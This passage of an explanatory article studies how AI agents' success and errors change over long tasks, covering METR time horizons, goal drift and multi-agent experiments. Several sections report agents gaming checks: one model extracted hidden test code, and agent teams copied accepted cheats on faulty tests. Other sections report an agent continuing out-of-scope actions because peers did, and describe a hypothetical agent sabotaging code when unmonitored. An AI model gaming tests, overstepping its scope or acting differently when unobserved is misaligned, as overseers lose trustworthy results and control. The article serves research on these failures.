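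3. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt either passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

Version 1.1 of the collection contains 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

A March 2026 note from METR gives the formula for the curve. If *h* is an agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which its predicted chance of success is one half, then its predicted chance of completing a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ), where *β* sets how steeply success falls with length. The chance is 80% when (*t*/*h*)ᵝ equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). With a *β* of 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a *β* of 0.6 it is about a tenth. Both horizons come from the same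 fit of *h* and *β*, so an agent's results on easy tasks can change its 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions. The people METR timed had little background on each task, like a contractor on the first day, so an experienced employee who already knew the project could often finish sooner. In other fields, METR found similar growth over time but horizons of very different lengths.

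METR does not count the agent's steps, so nobody can convert a horizon directly into an error rate per step. But one can check whether success falls with human working time in the same way that it falls with steps in the simple model, *p*ⁿ.

### A half-life for agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a model in which an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured by the time a human would take. This means that its hazard rate is constant. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task would then have a 25% chance on a four-hour task and a 12.5% chance on a six-hour one. Ord compares this to radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the agent's half-life.

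The same calculation explains why an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work is unlikely to complete two days' work. This applies only when the two days form one connected task. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

A constant hazard rate also fixes the ratio between any two horizons. The horizon at a success rate of *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, which gives about a third for 80%, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. In METR's first study, from March 2025, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio was about 0.25, while a constant hazard rate predicts 0.32, and Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

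Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human results fit the pattern less well. People's success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would put it at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20%. One possible reason is that people are better at correcting failed subtasks. Another is that METR's human results combine people of different abilities, and the more able ones account for a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer.

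### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that agents did not have a constant hazard rate. Ord accepted the result the following month in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which engineers often use to describe how long machine parts last. It gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ). The scale, *λ*, stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape, *k*, sets how the hazard rate changes. If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If *k* is above 1, it rises, as it does for a part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, it falls, as it would if most failures came early.

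An extra parameter always lets a curve fit at least as well, so a better fit alone would not have convinced Ord. But *k* was also significantly below 1 for every model, and mostly around 0.6. With a *k* of 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is 60% lower than at one hour. For the people who attempted the tasks, *k* was about 0.37, which makes the drop 77%.

The 50% horizon alone does not distinguish these curves. The table shows what each curve implies at other success rates and task lengths for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which was METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In the Weibull columns, the horizon at a success rate of *p* is 12 hours × (ln(*p*)/ln(0.5))^(1/*k*).

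| | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 (agents) | Weibull, *k* = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | half a second |
| 90% horizon | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 34 minutes |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Compared with a constant hazard rate, a falling one makes an agent more likely to complete tasks longer than its 50% horizon, but less likely to complete shorter ones. The Weibull curve would therefore suit a company that wants an agent to attempt a very long project and can tolerate most attempts failing, while a constant hazard rate would suit one that wants short jobs done almost without fail. The half-second figure for people should not be taken literally, because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the range of the data.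 The 37-second figure for agents comes from the same kind of extrapolation.

As models improved, *λ* rose but *k* hardly changed. Newer models have a lower hazard rate at every length, but the rate falls with length in about the same way as for older ones. METR found something similar with its own curve in its March note. A version with the same steepness for every model predicted results on unseen tasks better than one with the steepness fitted separately for each model. In METR's first study, the 50% and 80% horizons also doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days respectively.

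Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to break the pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. Ord expected this model's *k* to be closer to that of people, and was puzzled when the estimate was close to that of other agents. A mistake in METR's fitting method, present until March 2026, may explain some of the gap between the two horizons. It made all the curves too shallow, which generally lowered the 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models.

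### Hard tasks or accumulating errors

METR's data do not show when in a run an agent went wrong, so they can't establish that agents get safer as they work, perhaps because they come to understand the task. A medical survival study follows the same patients over time, whereas METR compares agents' results on short tasks with their results on different, longer tasks. An agent that fails an eight-hour task may have made the mistake that caused the failure in the first minute or the last. The "hazard rate" therefore describes how success varies between tasks, and it matches what happens within a run only if tasks of different lengths are otherwise alike.

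Ord pointed out in 2025 that some tasks may be riskier than others per minute of work, and that mixing them can make the overall hazard rate appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent's success rate halves with every 2 hours of task length for half of all tasks, and with every 32 hours for the other half. Its overall success rate is then 50% on 6-hour tasks. If the overall hazard rate were constant, success would drop to 25% at 12 hours and 6% at 24, but in this example it is 39% and 30%. At 12 hours, the agent fails nearly all the riskier tasks, so almost all of its successes are on the safer ones. The 80% horizon is about 1.3 hours, which is 22% of the 50% horizon, compared with 32% under a constant hazard rate.

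In METR's results, GPT-5's success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between an hour and a half and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all succeed on only 1 task in 64 and all fail on another 1 in 64.

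An agent's success rate could fall with task length even if errors did not build up during a run. For example, an agent might complete every task for which it has the necessary skills and fail all others. Longer tasks tend to require more skills and are more likely to require one the agent lacks, so its success rate would fall with length. But the agent would fail as soon as it needed the missing skill, however few steps it had taken, and shortening its history or correcting its earlier mistakes would not help.

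However, the results for GPT-5 do not rule out compounding. An agent with a 5% chance of completing a task has a 74% chance of failing six times in a row, and its chance of success might be that low because the task has many steps where something can go wrong. The results show that length alone does not determine the risk, but they do not show what makes some tasks hard. The clustering of mistakes in the annotated runs did not show this either.

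Retrying a task helps if the agent failed by chance, but not if it cannot do the task. If the agent had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task near the horizon, three attempts would produce at least one success on 87.5% of the tasks. If it instead always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and averaged 50% on the rest, three attempts would solve at most about 63%.

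To measure how much length itself contributes, researchers would have to lengthen a task without changing its kind, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running sum. This is difficult with realistic work. METR's prototypical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of what the programmer has already tried. Cutting such a task in half would remove much of the difficulty, and adding unrelated bugs would produce several shorter tasks.

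### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

For many jobs, an 80% chance of success is too low to be useful. But the higher the required success rate, the more the estimated horizon depends on the choice of curve. Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's *log-logistic* curve fit the data about equally well, with the log-logistic slightly ahead. Yet the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long with the Weibull as with the log-logistic. Ord slightly favors the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain".

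Measuring a failure rate as low as 1% would require many more tasks of similar length than METR has. An agent would have to complete about 300 independent tasks of about the same length without a failure before one could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 1%. METR has 228 tasks, ranging in length from a second to more than 20 hours. Repeating each task 100 times would help little, because an agent that succeeds at a task once is likely to succeed at it again, so most of the repeats would reveal little about other tasks.

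The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them had a broken scoring program or a misleading instruction, even a perfect agent could not score above 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. For reasons like these, METR does not publish 99% horizons, though it expects them to grow at about the same rate as the horizons it does publish. If so, the trend in 50% horizons can show how fast 99% horizons are growing, but not how long they are today.

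Failures on easy tasks also distort the 50% horizon. The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, especially if it is steep. Agents occasionally fail these tasks, and the fit can account for that only by making the whole curve shallower, which also raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. METR demonstrated this in its March note by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only removed failures.

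The note also includes fits of about ten other curves, including the Weibull and some that assume no particular shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The gap between the two horizons, which was one of Ord's original clues about compounding, therefore depends partly on METR's choice of curve.

### Agents that outgrow the tasks

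Measuring an agent's time horizon requires some tasks that the agent fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, which left little evidence of where its abilities ended. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval around METR's 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

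METR also knows least about the length of its longest tasks. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had successfully timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In the March note's analysis, 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Errors this large probably inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks that appear longest are more likely to have been overestimated. According to the note, correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

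A handful of tasks can also change a horizon estimate substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Training on the published tasks could have caused this, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them. The model did especially well on a few published tasks about optimizing machine-learning code, a kind of work it is generally good at.

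The growth rate is less sensitive to these problems than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same number cancels out in year-to-year comparisons. An error might not cancel out if the more able people attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

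### When the agent cheats

Automatic scoring can count a run as a success even when the agent cheated. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and people then review them. Under its standard rule, METR counts an attempt as a failure if the agent cheated.

This rule greatly affected the results of METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent sometimes made preliminary submissions to find out what the hidden tests were, and in one case it extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer. METR detected such behavior more often with this model than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same basic agent software. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when METR counted cheating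 as failure, 71 hours when it removed the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

METR considered none of the three figures robust, and each rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes the agent could not do the task honestly, though it may never have tried. Excluding attempts that involved cheating assumes the remaining attempts are typical, which they may not be. Counting cheating as success gives the agent credit for finding the answer instead of working it out. The two larger figures are also far longer than any of the tasks, which take at most 30 hours. When the agent fails few of the longest tasks, the data barely limit how far the fitted curve can extend.

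METR concluded from other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of existing ones at software and research tasks. But the highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

Cheating also makes it harder to infer compounding from the curve. An agent that looks for the hidden tests in its first few steps has not accumulated any errors, but it lowers the success rate as much as one that loses track of the problem after 300 steps. If agents cheat more on long tasks because those are harder to do honestly, the curve will fall more steeply with length even if earlier mistakes do not cause later ones.

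### Growth in 2026 and work that is hard to check

METR's first study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the version 1.1 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or a little over four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that rapid progress has continued but become harder to measure.

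If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, the 99% horizon will reach the current 50% horizon within a few years. With a constant hazard rate, this takes about six doublings, or about 26 months. With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, it takes about ten doublings, or a little over three and a half years. Both figures assume that the shape of the curve stays the same, as it has so far.

The update also covers much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The agents did worse on tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI abilities, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments but did not match human performance. Reinforcement learning is easiest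 to use where a program can check the answer, as in coding and math, and harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

Slow feedback may also make it harder for an agent to recover from its mistakes. Rahman and colleagues attributed software agents' frequent recoveries to feedback from tests, but a poorly chosen research question may seem reasonable until an agent has spent weeks working on it. Agents can often check their own work on tasks that are scored automatically, so the horizons in METR's main chart probably come from conditions where mistakes are unusually easy to fix.

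As part of a broader critique, Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other ways in which METR's original tasks were easier than ordinary work, which METR has acknowledged. The agents did not have to deal with other agents, they seldom had to economize on a limited resource, and few tasks were unforgiving of mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no help in predicting whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. This goes too far if it is taken to mean that agents aren't improving, since the growth in time horizons has held up under many different analyses. It is a stronger objection to using a 12-hour horizon to decide which 12-hour jobs one can safely hand over to an agent.

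METR's own findings support this objection. Agents did worse on messier tasks in its first study, and in follow-up work their success rates dropped substantially when METR judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents succeeded 46% of the time on real research tasks inside the company that would take a person two to four hours.

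## Random scatter, steady bias and habits that spread between agents

A time horizon shows how often an agent fails, but not whether it makes the same mistake each time. As with the misread date, voting across attempts helps only if the mistakes differ. If every attempt makes the same mistake, people can detect it only by comparing the results with a known right answer.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of error dominates as models work for longer. Most of the researchers came from Anthropic and its fellowship program. The title refers to a blog post in which one of them, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), suggested that smarter entities tend to behave less coherently. If so, a very capable AI might fail by acting erratically rather than by steadily pursuing an unintended goal.

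### Splitting the error in two

Hägele and colleagues had each model attempt the same question or task about 30 times. They measured bias as the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance as the average squared distance between the individual results and that average. Together these make up the whole error:

error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model gets the same wrong result every time, and 1 if its results vary but are right on average.

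For coding tasks, each automatic test scores 1 if the agent's code passes and 0 if it fails, and the correct score is always 1. If a test fails in a share *f* of the runs, its average score is 1 − *f*, so the squared bias is *f*² and the variance is *f*(1 − *f*). These add up to *f*. The table applies this to three imaginary agents on a task with ten tests.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
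|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same three tests in every run | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails three tests at random in each run | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Fails one test at random in each run | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The third agent is the best of the three but also the most incoherent, because the measure describes the makeup of the errors, not their number. For a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. A test that always fails therefore counts as pure bias, even if the agent writes a different broken program each time. The multiple-choice version is more informative because it accounts for which wrong answers the model favored.

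### Longer runs and larger models

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. They answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about their attitudes to matters such as being shut down. They also fixed bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

Across these tasks, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer attempts scored about the same as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. Long coding runs therefore failed about as many tests as short ones, but it was harder to predict which tests they would fail.

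This doesn't prove that length causes scatter, because an agent that has already gone wrong may take longer to finish. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If extra reasoning caused scatter, the larger budget should have increased error-incoherence.

On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models had less bias and less variance on all the questions, but variance fell more slowly than bias on the hardest ones.

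A toy problem gave a clearer result. The researchers trained small networks to copy an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Like the imitation-trained driver, the networks learned from the optimizer's positions but then had to continue from their own, for 2,048 steps. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The networks made no random choices, so the variance was between runs with different starting points, not between repeated attempts at the same problem.

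Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for agents, which can't reset the world and try an action again.

### Can the measure detect a goal?

In their summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's measure has little to do with ordinary coherence. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" even though it hardly ever made mistakes, and a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would be perfectly coherent.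 The post also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best and provide little evidence about superintelligent systems. It accepts that the paper could fairly have reported the result on length.

One of the researchers agreed in reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and noted that the team had not examined whether errors within a single run point the same way. That kind of consistency matters most for compounding. In another reply, Sohl-Dickstein defended the underlying question of what the remaining errors of a powerful but imperfect model will look like.

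The measure is a poor detector of goals. An agent that got the same wrong result every time because it pursued an unwanted goal would show high bias, but so would an agent that lacked a skill. A goal can also look like scatter. Suppose an agent sabotages its code whenever it sees no sign of monitoring, which happens in 5% of runs, and otherwise does the job perfectly. The affected test passes 95% of the time, so its error-incoherence is 95%, although the agent follows the same rule in every run. Sorting the runs by whether monitoring was visible would reveal the rule, since the failure rate would be 0% when it was visible and 100% when it wasn't.

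A goal would not show up in the tests if it affected nothing they check. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals. They also believe training rewarded roughly the right behavior for the tasks they used. They worry that bias will come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing.

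### Drifting from an assigned goal

A more direct way to look for steady change is to assign an agent a goal and track how far its actions depart from that goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, did this with a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions set a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent also received news articles and emails that favored a competing goal, such as profit, but no instruction to switch goals. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget that went to suitable stocks, compared with a run without this pressure. If the share was 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

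All four models drifted when given a brief statement of the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The agents moved toward whichever goal the messages favored, though not equally far. Telling them explicitly to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other greatly reduced the drift.

That instruction was not enough when the agents had to change their behavior partway through. In another version, they first pursued profit as a means to an end, then had to notice that they had reached a target and switch to reducing emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost fully returned to its original goal even after 64. Agents were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks they already owned than to buy new ones.

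Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests the agents were continuing a pattern in their own history, much as in self-conditioning, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

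Models from 2025 resisted the pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the trading experiments.

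Some of the other models recognized the right goal but did not fully act on it. After the goal changed, they invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks. An agent that takes over another agent's work inherits a history. A test that starts without one would have missed this failure, much as tests with correct histories miss self-conditioning.

Drift can also follow a model's own preferences. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 successive programming requests and a rule to follow throughout. In one experiment, the rule told the agent to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code argued for keeping it. GPT-5 mini followed the rule in all ten runs at the start, but broke it in all ten by the ninth request. When the rule favored security and the comments argued for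 saving time, the model showed no comparable drift away from security.

The requests came in random order, so the rise was not due to harder requests coming later. But the agent saw more of the comments as it worked, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a longer run from that of repeated persuasion. Many people might also prefer an agent that insists on a security check. A test of only the first request would have found perfect obedience and missed the later rise.

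The direction of drift also varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke its rules without pressure, but under pressure it drifted toward privacy and security in some experiments. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes drifted away from privacy, and told the user that it was exporting personal records without anonymizing them. Several researchers have proposed measures of goal drift, but none has become standard, according to the review *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026).

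### Text passed from model to model

In the trading and coding experiments, researchers supplied most of the pressure, but text can also drift because of a model's own habits. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) asked a model to rephrase a text written by a person, continue it, or write something inspired by it. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 50 passes. The researchers tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was.

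Researchers have looked for *attractors*, values that repeatedly rewritten texts move toward wherever they start. Suppose a text takes 16 years of schooling to understand, the attractor is at 12 years, and each rewrite covers 5% of the remaining distance. The first rewrite lowers the difficulty by only 0.2 years, which a test of a single rewrite could easily miss. After 50 rewrites, the difficulty is about 12.3 years. The change shrinks with each rewrite, unlike a bias that adds the same amount at every step.

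Perez and colleagues estimated each attractor by fitting a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial value. For a line with intercept *I* and slope *s*, the attractor's position is *I*/(1 − *s*), the value at which the line predicts no change. Its strength is 1 − *s*, so a slope of 1 means no pull and a slope of 0 means that all texts end up at the same value. In the example, the slope is about 0.08 and the strength about 0.92. The method assumes a single end point, but texts from two Llama models split into two clusters by positivity.

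Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to near zero, so a steady bias isn't always harmful. Attractors were stronger when the model had more freedom. They were strongest when it continued a text and weakest when it rephrased one. The attractors' positions also differed between models. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them.

A single pass could also give the wrong ranking of models. When writing texts inspired by earlier ones, Mistral-7B was less toxic than Llama3-8B after one pass, but Llama3-8B was much less toxic after nine. In the document-editing experiments by Laban and colleagues, however, early rankings mostly matched later ones. The models in the telephone game were small or are now old, and they had no original to check against. An agent that keeps summarizing its own notes could face a similar problem if it discards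 the earlier versions.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents that work together read each other's results, so one agent's behavior can become another's starting point. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of the agents used one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

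Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed the faulty test, or by stopping and reporting the problem. It cheated if it made its program return the wrong answer to pass that test.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

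Some of that difference may arise because cheats appear more often on problems where cheating is easy. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record and compared agents working on the same problems. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

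The 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced this kind of increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Ordinary solo tests therefore missed the effects of both the team's instructions and its members.

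When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents can learn how to pass the faulty test even from a rejected cheat. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before acceptance, but 82% of agents still cheated if the record had already labeled the cheat as accepted.

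The habit also carried over to new problems. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on staying in the same conversation.

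In the largest experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbors' previous code. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no label marked any work as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so one cheating agent doesn't always lead others to cheat.

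A rough calculation shows how much a solo test could miss. If each agent has a 7% chance of cheating on its own, a team of 16 has a 69% chance of containing at least one agent that cheats. If the record shows that the cheating was accepted and 94% of the team then cheats, an average of about ten agents per team will cheat in the next round, compared with about one at the solo rate. A developer could still find the problem without running a whole team by showing a single agent a record that contains accepted cheating.

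Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. During a July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one agent recognized that its actions were outside the intended scope but continued. Redwood Research quotes its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it". But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it isn't clear how strongly the behavior spread. Agents were unlikely to find the message board they shared unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to persuade.

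### Does social bias grow too?

There is little direct evidence that social or demographic bias grows over an agent's steps. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI travel agent that books a flight with two stops instead of a direct one because of a stereotype about what the user would pay. The paper suggests that such assumptions "could compound over time" but does not measure whether they do.

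*From Single to Societal* (2025) studied agents with assigned identities and found that they treated men and white people as less trustworthy and favored members of their own group. These biases persisted over several rounds of interaction, but that doesn't show that they grew. Perez and colleagues also cite earlier work in which chains of models showed human-like gender stereotypes. That work is more relevant to whether biases compound, but it examined retold stories rather than decisions about people.

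Unequal outcomes can grow even if the bias at each step stays the same. Suppose a hiring process has five stages, and candidates from one group pass each stage 80% of the time, while equally qualified candidates from a second group pass 76% of the time. About 33% of the first group and 25% of the second get through all five. A gap of four percentage points at each stage, which a small test could miss, leaves the second group with 23% fewer offers.

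Researchers could test whether an agent's bias itself grows by following matched pairs of cases through a whole process and comparing the gap at each stage. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) uses such pairs in a simulated hospital, where two patients differ in only one demographic attribute and several agents share the decision about a scarce bed. A reviewing agent might catch bias that a single model would miss, but it could also create a false sense of safety if it shares the first agent's bias or has time to check only a few cases.

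## A shop run by a language model, in simulation and in an office

Few long tests of agents can be compared with the same task done in the real world. Running a vending machine is one that can, because Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI agents, has had language models do it both in a simulation and in real offices. The agent orders drinks and snacks, has them put in the machine, sets prices and pays a small fee. No single day's work is difficult, but it is hard to do this for months without losing track.

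### Months of simulated shopkeeping

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a 12-slot vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent could search the web, send emails, check its storage and bank balance, and keep notes. A second agent stood in for a human worker and could stock the machine, collect the cash and change the prices.

To buy stock, the agent looked up a wholesaler and emailed it, and GPT-4o wrote the reply using information about the real company. The goods arrived a few days after the order. Each action moved the clock forward five minutes to five hours. The agent could also skip to the next morning, when it received the sales figures and any new email. Customers never talked to the agent, and a formula determined how much they bought based on factors such as price, the day of the week and the weather.

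A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the agent saw only the latest 30,000 and had to keep notes on anything older. Each model had five runs, and its score was its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. One person also did the task for five hours. The table shows some of the results.

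| | Average final worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person on average, but only three of its five runs made money, compared with four of five for o3-mini. It sold nothing in its worst run. In its best, it tracked its stock and average daily sales, and noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the person missed.

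### How the runs went wrong

The failures usually started when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. After each order, it received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it told the second agent to stock the machine, although the goods might not come until later in the day. The second agent reported that the items were not there. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again later.

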